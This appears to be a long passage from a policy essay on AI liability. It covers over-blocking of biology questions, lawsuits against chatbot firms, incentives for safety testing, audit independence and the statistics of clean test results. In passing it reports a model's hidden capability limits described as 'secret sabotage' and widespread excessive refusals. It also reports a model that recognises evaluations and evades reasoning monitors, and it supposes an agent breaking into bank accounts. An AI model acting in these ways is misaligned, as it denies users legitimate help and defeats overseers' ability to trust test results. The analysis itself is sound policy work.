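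Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked. It believed that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed everyone else's access by weeks or months. By August, a new classifier had reduced biology-related blocking by about 85 per cent.

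The inequality partly supports the original decision. If misuse could do $100 billion of damage, even society as a whole would be better off blocking an answer worth one dollar whenever the risk of that misuse exceeded 1 in 100 billion. The loss to users was also meant to be small, because a less capable model would answer the blocked questions. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the developer interface, found no sign of this, and most of the blocked specialist exam questions they examined returned no text at all. Answering a student who is revising for a medical exam adds very little to the risk of a biological attack, so much of the blocking was probably excessive even by Anthropic's own reasoning.

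There is little evidence that legal liability caused these refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. Whether a developer was American or Asian did not predict the rate. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost nothing, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything. Amazon and Anthropic face much the same American injury law, yet Anthropic's models refused far more. A company's own view of the danger seems to affect refusals more than the law does.

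### Responses to lawsuits and to publicity

When a family sues over a teenager's death, the developer faces a possible judgment and press coverage at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one leads it to change the product.

Character.AI announced new protections for minors when Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and a separate model for teenagers that December, after a second suit. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25, citing news reports and questions from regulators. A day before that announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the *Garcia* case was still pending. According to the company's chief executive, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could remove its most dangerous legal exposure at a modest cost in revenue. The ban presumably protected some vulnerable teenagers and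 stopped many others from writing harmless stories with a chatbot, but the firm had little financial reason to find out how many were in each group.

OpenAI published a long post about its safeguards on the day in August 2025 that Adam Raine's parents sued it, and introduced parental controls a month later. It also said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with under-18s, even in creative writing. This rule closely matches the parents' allegation that their son had bypassed the safeguards by mentioning a story. It looks like a response to the lawsuit, but newspapers had reported the same detail, so OpenAI may have been responding to the coverage.

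Refusing was only part of OpenAI's response. In October, the company reported that an update developed with more than 170 clinicians had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent, which benefits users who would otherwise have received a bad answer or none. In the same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" about mental health, that this had made it less useful to many people, and that it would relax the limits for adults. The *Raine* case was still open, so the fear of losing customers evidently offset some of the fear of damages.

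Publicity can change a product without any lawsuit. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because users complained that it flattered them absurdly. Anthropic put hidden restrictions on Fable 5 that, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, made the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported in June that the company had reversed course after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

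The reversal gave critics a more honest product, but Anthropic expected it to cause some additional wrongful refusals until its classifiers improved. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's apology, which explains that people can probe visible safeguards and work around them, so keeping them robust would mean blocking more harmless requests.

### Remedies for over-blocking

A legislature could charge firms for wrongful refusals. In the original example, if the firm were charged 99 cents for refusing an answer worth a dollar, it would lose the full dollar by blocking, so it would make the same choice as society. Users know when a chatbot has refused them, so refusals are easier to detect than most injuries. But nobody would sue over 99 cents, and a regulator would struggle to value each answer. A limit on the overall refusal rate, like China's 5 per cent limit on its test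 questions, is easier to enforce.

Such a limit could reward the wrong firms if used alone. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse and tried each one five times. Three of the models with low overall refusal rates, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, each refused only one of the 75 attempts. A more informative measure is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 did best on this measure, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. The measure is imperfect because its "dangerous" prompts describe research that could be legitimate. Half of the 18 leading models also often gave partial, heavily qualified help with the riskiest prompts, which a refusal rate does not count.

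Appeal rights are more useful on platforms than in chatbots. Some people complain to platforms to silence their opponents (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2021), so anyone whose post is deleted needs a way to object. A chatbot user with chest pain cannot wait three days for someone to review a refusal, and cannot count on rephrasing the question either. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the 1,115 rare disease questions that Fable 5 had refused, it refused 91 per cent of them again.

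Appeals make more sense for a suspended account or for a scientist who needs regular access. Anthropic now checks the credentials of some life scientists and gives them models with looser biology safeguards. This reduces over-blocking because a verified researcher is less likely to misuse an answer, but it doesn't help a student or an anxious patient. Gahntz (2023) suggested in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that firms could report how often they reject prompts and why. One of his examples was Midjourney, an image generator that had blocked the word "cervix" to try to prevent sexual images. Regular reports could expose such crude filters without requiring each user to appeal.

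Limiting liability to systemic failure more directly reduces a firm's incentive to block too much. If a firm with adequate processes owes nothing for an occasional harmful answer, refusing one more doubtful question saves it no money. Andres and Slivko note that German legislators confined NetzDG's fines to systematic failures for this reason, and the law still appears to have reduced hateful posts. NetzDG's record is at least more encouraging than that of FOSTA, which led a firm to close a whole service. The drawback is that an injured person may receive nothing, and the firm has little reason to improve once a regulator considers its processes adequate.

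Courts can instead count benefits when they decide whether an output was wrongful, as the risk-utility test for defective designs and the American test of unfairness already allow. In the example, a court that counted the full dollar of value would not penalise an answer with a risk of 1 in 500,000, so the firm could safely give it. But the court sees one badly injured person and none of the 499,999 people whom the answer helped. If courts wrongly penalised even 5 per cent of injuries from reasonable answers, an answer with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would cost the firm 2.5 cents on average. The firm would gain only one cent from the answer, so it would still refuse to give it.

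Clearer rules should reduce such errors. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear and narrow moderation rules based on existing law. But even a precise law may be enforced through imprecise filters. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, found that Facebook wrote increasingly precise rules about hate speech, but the AI systems that enforced them behaved more like a flexible standard, with results that users could not easily predict.

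Crediting firms for the benefits of their answers seems the best remedy where victims need compensation, because it makes firms weigh those benefits while leaving them liable for careless answers. Where a regulator fines firms without compensating anyone, a systemic test is probably simpler. Both approaches require knowing how many harmless questions a firm refuses with its production filters on.

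## When liability makes firms test their systems, and when it makes them avoid testing

A developer must measure both the benefits and the dangers of an answer before it can weigh them against each other. Test results, audits and monitoring data are safety evidence if they could change a well-informed person's estimate of how often a system causes harm. This evidence costs money to produce, and a victim's lawyer may later read it to a jury. Whether a firm wants it depends heavily on what triggers its liability.

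### Testing as a purchase of information

Suppose a firm is about to release a chatbot that has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious defect, such as a tendency to mistake heart attacks for indigestion. The defect would cause $30 million of harm. A reliable test for it costs $1 million, and a complete fix costs $8 million.

If the firm neither tests nor fixes the chatbot, the expected harm is 20 per cent of $30 million, or $6 million. Fixing it without testing would cost $8 million, with an 80 per cent chance that there was nothing to fix. If the firm tests first, it spends $1 million and has a 20 per cent chance of spending another $8 million on the fix, for an expected total of $2.6 million. Testing therefore saves society an average of $3.4 million compared with doing nothing, but the firm's own saving depends on the law.

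| Form of liability | Firm's expected cost without testing | Firm's expected cost with testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, harm always detected | $6 million | $2.6 million | Tests |
| Liability only for defects the firm knew about | Nothing | $2.6 million | Does not test |
| Strict liability, harm detected 10 per cent of the time, penalty equal to the harm | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | Does not test |

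If harm is detected only 10 per cent of the time, a firm that finds the defect expects to pay $3 million if it leaves the defect alone, so it won't spend $8 million on the fix. The test is then worthless to the firm because no result would change what it does. The firm would fix a known defect if the detection probability were above about 27 per cent, but it would pay for the test only above about 43 per cent. Between those figures, it would fix a defect that somebody else pointed out but would not look for one itself. Raising the penalty to make up for undetected harm would bring the cost of not testing back to $6 million.

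A higher penalty does not encourage testing if the firm is liable only for defects it knew about, since a firm that never tests pays nothing. It would refuse even a free test, because finding the defect would oblige it to spend $8 million. The American copyright safe harbour and the EU's rule for hosted content come close to this form of liability, as both depend on what a platform knows.

### Strict liability and negligence in theory

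Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how firms without insurance decide whether to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his finding that strict liability leads these firms to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The firm pays for the test, the fix and the harm, so its costs are the same as society's.

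The result for negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court looks only at how much care the firm took or also asks whether it should have informed itself. Kaplow and Shavell argued in the same year that some versions can produce too much testing, because a firm that meets the required standard escapes liability. Suppose the $8 million fix reduced the harm from $30 million to $10 million instead of preventing it. A firm that found and fixed the defect would owe nothing for the remaining $10 million, so knowing about the defect would save it $4.4 million on average. Society would save only $2.4 million, because the victims would still bear the remaining harm. The firm might therefore pay $4 million for a test that was not worth that much to society.

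Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that Shavell's argument for strict liability assumes victims can get evidence from a source other than the firm. Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that the product caused the injury, so the case fails if only the firm could have done the necessary research and it didn't. In practice, strict liability may then work much more like the last row of the table than the first.

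Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a firm that dislikes risk and can buy cover at a fair price. Suppose the fix cost $28 million instead of $8 million. An untested firm could insure against the $30 million loss for a premium of $6 million. If it instead tested for free and bought no insurance, it would face a 20 per cent chance of a $28 million bill, which is only $400,000 cheaper on average. A cautious firm might prefer the predictable premium and skip the test. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging firms with bad records more when they renew.

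### When firms must disclose what they learn

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that requiring firms to disclose any danger they discover can reduce how much they discover. In their model, a firm does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because many silent firms have never tested.

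Suppose a chatbot is worth $100 a year to each customer, costs nothing to produce, and is equally likely to be safe or to do each customer an average of $140 of harm. Customers cannot claim compensation, and the firm charges as much as they will pay.

| Rule | Price if untested | Price if tested and safe | Price if tested and dangerous | Value of the test per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm must disclose results | $30 | $100 | No sales | $20 |
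| Firm may keep results secret, and a quarter of firms test | $20 | $100 | $20 | $40 |

When disclosure is mandatory, customers expect $70 of harm from an untested chatbot and will pay $30 for it. When disclosure is voluntary, they expect $80 of harm from a silent firm's chatbot, since some silent firms are hiding bad results, and will pay only $20. This makes the test twice as valuable to a firm, which can disclose a good result to avoid suspicion or hide a bad one and lose only the price of the test, so more firms will test.

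Customers do not necessarily benefit from the extra testing that voluntary disclosure encourages. In this example, they buy every chatbot whose maker discloses no test results, including those the maker knows are dangerous, so mandatory disclosure is better even though fewer firms test. Voluntary disclosure can be better when the additional favourable results persuade people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for telling which effect is larger.

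The same problem arises under negligence, because firms in the model take the required care and owe nothing for the harm that remains. Strict liability removes this problem. Customers who expect full compensation do not mind the risk, so a bad test result does not lower the price. The firm still wants to know the risk because it must pay for injuries. If customers can protect themselves, the firm may even want to publish bad results. For example, warning that a chatbot is unreliable about chest pain could reduce the number of injuries the firm has to pay for.

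This is a good argument for combining disclosure duties with strict liability, but it does not apply to people who never bought the product. If someone else's AI agent empties a person's bank account, that person had no chance to read the test results and pay less for the agent.

### Toxic products

Wagner's evidence that firms choose ignorance comes from the chemical industry. In the 1990s, more than 80 per cent of the chemicals on the American market had no toxicity research. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) concluded that people could not find even the most basic safety facts about most of the important chemicals.

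A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must show that the chemical can cause that cancer. Wagner writes that this proof may be missing either because experiments cannot answer the question or only because nobody paid for ordinary tests. As an example of the first, researchers would need about six million rodents to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. American courts make the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty, which gives a manufacturer that does no research what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

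A manufacturer that does test may face a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts protect a firm whose research matched the best science of its day, but others do not, and victims' lawyers can often choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the research fell even slightly short, the firm loses that protection and the victim can use any bad results against it. Similarly, Wagner (2004) argues that environmental laws do not require firms to assess the harm they might cause, and impose extra regulation on firms that do.

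The lack of research does not prove that liability deterred it, because tests also cost money, regulators seldom demanded them, and customers could not tell a tested product from an untested one. Wagner acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied how liability rules affected this kind of research. The argument also applies only to harms that appear long after exposure, since immediate injuries are easier to trace to their cause.

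Some AI harms are easier to trace to a cause than others. If a man follows a chatbot's advice and has a heart attack that evening, he has a transcript and a hospital record as evidence. But if a teenager becomes depressed after a year of conversations, the chatbot is one possible cause among many, much like a chemical in a cancer case. Outsiders can put questions to a public chatbot themselves, whereas manufacturers often kept a chemical's composition secret. Ignorance is therefore a less reliable defence for an AI developer than for a chemical manufacturer, though outsiders cannot see what happened to the chatbot's users.

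### How jurors respond to risk analysis

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors penalise companies for analysing risks. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about car accidents involving a company that had decided against a safety improvement. Those told that the company had first compared the improvement's cost with its benefits were more likely to award punitive damages. Companies that had put a higher value on safety in their calculations received larger penalties, apparently because jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

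Real juries had made some very large awards in similar cases. In 1994 a six-year-old boy died in South Carolina when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tools. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a child's life, when they should compare the total cost for all vehicles with the number of deaths the change would prevent.

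The Chrysler case is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the family's lawyers also accused the company of concealing the defect. A jury could reasonably punish concealment whether or not anyone had done a calculation. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising after the outrage over the Ford Pinto, for which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change on cost-benefit grounds.

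In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the awards depended on how lawyers presented the analysis. According to Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer mistakes than jurors in assessing risks and damages.

These experiments involved companies that knew about a risk and accepted it, so they reveal little about how juries treat a firm that finds a defect and fixes it. The two situations are connected, however, because a thorough test finds small defects as well as large ones. Suppose the test in the original example could also reveal three minor defects, each of which has a 20 per cent chance of existing, would do $2 million of harm and would cost $8 million to fix. The right decision is to leave them and compensate the victims. But if the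 firm expects a jury to add $20 million in punitive damages for writing that decision down, it will fix every minor defect it finds. That adds $3.6 million to the expected cost of testing, which is more than the $3.4 million that testing saved. The firm therefore stops testing, and the large defect goes undetected.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance for companies that gives the example of an engineer who e-mails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. The engineer thinks this is helpful, but the guidance warns that the e-mail may later be used against the company.

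Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that good safety records reduce a careful developer's liability. They cite interview research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that a nuclear operator with thorough records would be in a better legal position. This is plausible under negligence, where a firm that has tested and fixed its product can use the records to prove its care. But an AI developer can often avoid learning about its product's risks more easily than a nuclear operator, which cannot open a plant without satisfying a regulator.

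### Meta's internal research

Meta is the best-documented recent example of a firm whose own research helped the people suing it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies of Instagram. According to one slide, the app worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Lawyers for families, schools and states later obtained many more documents through the courts.

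In Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study, people stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, those who gave up Facebook reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed, because people who expected to feel better without Facebook might report that they did. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence of harm. Both could be partly right, but a firm that wanted an answer could have paid for a better study.

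At the Los Angeles trial in early 2026, jurors heard about Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had carried out with the University of Chicago. It found little connection between parental supervision and teenagers' ability to control their social media use, which was awkward for Meta because it had promoted parental controls as a remedy. Nobody can tell how much the survey contributed to the verdict against Meta.

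Some evidence suggests that Meta became more cautious about research. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that, after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked studies of children in virtual reality. One researcher described an order to delete a recording in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. A month later, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold documents in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or block findings about teenagers.

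The restrictions reportedly followed a leak rather than a verdict, which suggests that bad publicity did at least as much as liability to change Meta's behaviour. The 180 studies also show that a company may keep doing research because it needs the results to run its business. The greater risk is probably that it stops studying the questions whose answers would most help a plaintiff.

### AI developers' own tests in court

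Complaints against AI developers have begun to use the developers' own test results as evidence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents rely on two scores OpenAI published for GPT-4o, the model their son used. It scored 100 per cent in tests with single messages about self-harm, but about 74 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. The longer test was more realistic and therefore more useful to the public, but it also strengthened the parents' argument that OpenAI had released a model that became less safe as a conversation went on.

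The parents also allege, citing OpenAI's monitoring data, that its software flagged 377 messages in their son's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the company did not intervene. If OpenAI had never built the software, its lawyers would not have to explain why nobody acted on the flags, but they might have a harder time explaining why a company with hundreds of millions of users did not look for signs that users were suicidal.

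A firm can also hurt its case in court by saying it lacks evidence that later turns up. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 involving Tesla's Autopilot driving software, Tesla said it could not find key data from the car. An engineer working for the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's computer. Jurors heard that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along, which left them little reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt. In August 2025 they ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

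These cases do not show that AI developers are testing less. OpenAI published its GPT-4o scores voluntarily and has continued to publish safety tests since the lawsuit. Leading developers have other reasons to test, including customers, regulators and their own promises. The incentive to avoid evidence is probably stronger for a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model and has no reputation for safety to protect.

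### When the test itself is a crime

British law used to discourage one kind of test more directly. It is a crime to create a sexual image of a child, even with AI, so a developer who tested an image generator's safeguards by asking for one might have committed that crime. Developers could test separately whether a model could generate images of children and whether it could generate pornography, but they had to guess whether it would combine the two, and often found out only after someone had made and shared the images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated images in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

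The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to authorise developers and child protection organisations to run these tests, and gives authorised testers a defence if they are prosecuted. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults made without their consent. The government said experts would help design safeguards to stop the images from leaking and to protect the people who have to look at them.

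The defence removes a legal risk that greater liability could not have overcome, since a firm will not commit a serious crime to avoid paying damages. But it permits testing without requiring it. The children's charity NSPCC argued that developers should have to test, because a firm that prefers not to know the results can still decline. The defence also does not cover other dangerous tests, such as asking an agent to break into a real company's network.

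### A duty to test

The most direct remedy is to require firms to test. A firm liable only for defects it knew about would test if it were sure to be fined more than $2.6 million for not testing. A legislature could impose this duty without knowing whether the defect existed, which is why Casper and colleagues favour such duties while evidence is scarce. They distinguish rules about how a developer works, such as a duty to assess risks and keep records, from rules about what a system may do. They argue that uncertainty about AI's dangers is a reason to impose a duty to investigate quickly, even if it may be a reason to delay a ban.

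Critics say that compulsory assessments are burdensome and could be used against firms in lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Requiring every firm to write down the risks it accepted may also make jurors less suspicious, because having such a document would no longer suggest unusual callousness, though its contents may still be shocking.

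It is harder to require a good test than to require some test. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test whether a mattress catches fire but not whether its smoke is poisonous. An AI developer would have more freedom in choosing its tests. Suppose a $100,000 test finds the $30 million defect only one time in ten. A firm that is liable only for known defects would expect to pay $260,000 with this test, compared with $2.6 million with the reliable one. It would choose the weak test, which satisfies a duty to test, and leave $5.4 million of expected harm in place. Such a duty therefore achieves little unless someone other than the firm has a say in the test or the tester.

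### Liability for what a firm should have known

A court can instead treat a firm as if it had done the research a reasonable firm would have done. In 1973, a federal appeals court ruling in the case of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. In the original example, failing to spend $1 million on a test that saves $3.4 million overall would be careless, so a firm that did not test would pay for the $30 million of harm if the defect existed.

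The victim still has to show what the test would have found. If victims can do this in only 30 per cent of cases when the firm has no records, not testing costs the firm $1.8 million on average, less than the $2.6 million it would spend on testing and fixing. The firm would test only if victims succeeded more than about 43 per cent of the time. This is Wagner's main objection to relying on the standard for toxic products, and it applies to any AI harm that is hard to trace.

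*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should require firms to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. This builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court requires a firm to produce the research it had a duty to do but neglected.

In 2005, DuPont settled a lawsuit by residents of Ohio and West Virginia over a chemical called C8, which it had released into their drinking water. It agreed to pay for a panel of independent scientists, and about 69,000 people took part in a health survey. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between C8 and six diseases, including kidney cancer. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours paid about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims. The research gave the residents the proof they needed, but a company might not want to commission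 such research on its own when the results could lead to such a large bill.

A knowledge remedy for chatbots could be faster, because a developer can rerun old conversations and test several versions of a model within weeks, but it would still come after people had been hurt.

### Europe's evidence rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive is meant to stop firms from benefiting when victims cannot get evidence. An injured person who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the firm disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise.

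The disclosure duty is effective against a firm that hides a bad test, because hiding it now leads a court to presume what the test would have helped to prove. The duty is less effective against a firm that never tested, since a court can make the firm search and organise the information it has but cannot make it disclose research it never did. On its own, the duty could discourage testing, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model of mandatory disclosure.

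Other parts of the Directive reduce that danger. A court must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. For a chatbot that misses heart attacks, an outside test with a few hundred written cases might show that a defect was likely. The developer would then need its own data to rebut the presumption.

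Under the Directive, a firm can usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is not enough that the firm itself didn't know about the defect, and member states may remove the defence in some cases.

A court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. This could make a duty to test much stronger, because a firm that skipped a required test might lose a lawsuit as well as pay a fine. It is not yet clear which of the AI Act's duties count as such requirements. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to run adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but courts may decide that this is a duty to manage risk, not a product safety requirement.

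The European approach seems the most promising of these remedies for injuries to individuals, because missing evidence counts against the side that could have produced it. California's reversed burden of proof for defective designs works in a similar way, but neither approach helps a victim who never suspects that the chatbot caused the injury.

### Keeping audits confidential

If firms avoid testing because the results may reach a jury, a legislature could keep the results out of court. American evidence law has a similar rule for repairs. A victim generally cannot use a repair that a firm made after an accident to prove that the firm was at fault, because firms might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Most courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A few courts have protected internal reviews, beginning with a 1970 case about hospital staff meetings,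 but most federal courts have been reluctant to do so.

The effect of confidentiality depends on the form of liability. Confidentiality works reasonably well under strict liability, where the firm pays for harm whether or not it knew of the defect. In the example with three minor defects, it would remove the fear of punitive damages and make the test worthwhile again. But if a firm is liable only for known defects, keeping its tests confidential could stop a victim from proving what the firm knew. The firm could then find the $30 million defect, leave it in place and pay nothing.

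Firms can already keep some findings secret by having lawyers commission the work, but this has had bad effects in cybersecurity. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, in case a court ordered the company to disclose it. As a result, the company's own engineers learned less about how to prevent the next breach.

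Rewarding firms for acting on an audit is safer than letting them keep it secret. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover any profit the company made by breaking the law. An AI regulator could make the same offer without preventing injured people from seeing the audit.

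### Protecting outside researchers

Outsiders can sometimes produce evidence that a firm would prefer not to have. Whether the firm welcomes them probably depends on its liability. If it must pay for all harm, a researcher who finds the $30 million defect before release saves it the cost of a test. If it is liable only for defects it knows about, the same discovery leaves it with an $8 million repair bill, so it has a reason to keep researchers out.

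Many AI companies' terms of use forbid people from trying to defeat their safeguards, and a researcher who does so may lose access or face a lawsuit. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour that would protect people who test safety in good faith from both. Later that year the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for such research, mainly because it thought that company policies, rather than copyright law, were the obstacle. Casper and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to document whether they offer a safe harbour.

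The threat of a lawsuit can discourage research even when the lawsuit would fail. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars in lost advertising after the group published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. A university researcher without a legal team might have given up long before the ruling.

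A safe harbour for researchers needs conditions, because criminals probe the same weaknesses. Software companies commonly ask researchers to report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and avoid looking at other people's data. Similar conditions would suit chatbot testing, provided the developer could not use the waiting period to suppress the findings indefinitely. As with reports of false statements about people, a private report would strengthen a later victim's case.

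Protecting researchers from lawsuits does not give them access to the data and models they need. They can ask a chatbot about chest pain thousands of times, but they cannot tell how many real users received the same answer or what happened to those users. They also cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

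## How commissioned safety evidence can be made trustworthy

Much of the evidence about an AI system will come from tests that the developer runs or pays for, because outsiders see only part of what the developer can measure. Whether a regulator, court or customer should believe the results depends on what the tests could have detected and who controlled them.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a firm gives its chatbot 10,000 test conversations that are representative of real use, and finds no dangerous answer. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

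*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a system's failure rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 trials would find no failures about 5 per cent of the time. When such a test finds none, statisticians therefore treat 3 in 10,000 as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a day could fail in 300,000 of them without contradicting this test result.

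To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million, the firm would need about 30 million clean trials, and even that rate would allow 100 failures a day. Somebody also has to judge every answer. If a doctor charged $5 per answer, judging all 30 million would cost $150 million. A second AI model could grade them for much less, but it would miss some failures. If it caught only half of them, a clean result from 10,000 trials would be no stronger evidence than a perfectly graded one from 5,000. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same 100 questions are much closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000.

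Testers need fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous subjects. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about chest pain. If 30,000 trials on chest pain produce no failure, the failure rate on that subject is below about 1 in 10,000, so such failures affect fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations overall. Testing a random sample of all conversations would take a thousand times as many trials to establish the same limit.

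But the firm can concentrate its tests only on dangers that somebody has thought of. A test about chest pain would not have revealed that a model breaks into bank accounts to make its user rich. To find behaviour that nobody has listed, the firm still needs very large samples of ordinary use, which in practice probably means monitoring the system after release.

### When the test differs from real use

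Running more trials does not correct for testing with the wrong questions. OpenAI published two scores for GPT-4o's answers about self-harm. Both could be accurate, but only the test with longer conversations resembled how Adam Raine had used the model.

Outside testers often cannot choose representative questions because they cannot see users' real conversations. They also cannot inspect the filters between the model and the user, and the developer may change the system a week after the test ends.

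A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a safety report called a system card. According to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but its results may show only how it behaves when it expects to be checked.

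Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, but recognises nine tests in ten and always answers those safely. In 10,000 trials, the tester would expect about one failure instead of ten, and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If the model could not recognise tests, a run with no failures would be almost impossible. Adding trials would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in testing, but that rate would still be a tenth of the rate in real use.

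Car regulators have faced this problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

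The equivalent for a chatbot is to replay real users' conversations, with identifying details removed, or to sample its answers in live use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an honest developer might not know that its own results were misleading.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

An outside auditor could in principle correct many of these faults. But the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire them again. The auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting a serious defect, and may attract others by gaining a reputation for leniency.

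A firm can mislead people by choosing which test results to publish, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a chatbot fails in 3 of every 10,000 trials, so a test of 10,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. A firm that commissions 14 such tests and publishes only the best result has a better than even chance of being able to report no failures. A regulator could prevent this by making firms register each test before it begins, as leading medical journals require for clinical trials, so that readers can see which results are missing.

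*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence from credit ratings on the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own assessors. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Despite many calls for reform, Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, so they tested a change themselves.

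### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, with the help of its pollution regulator. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and sent the readings to the regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate over a false report.

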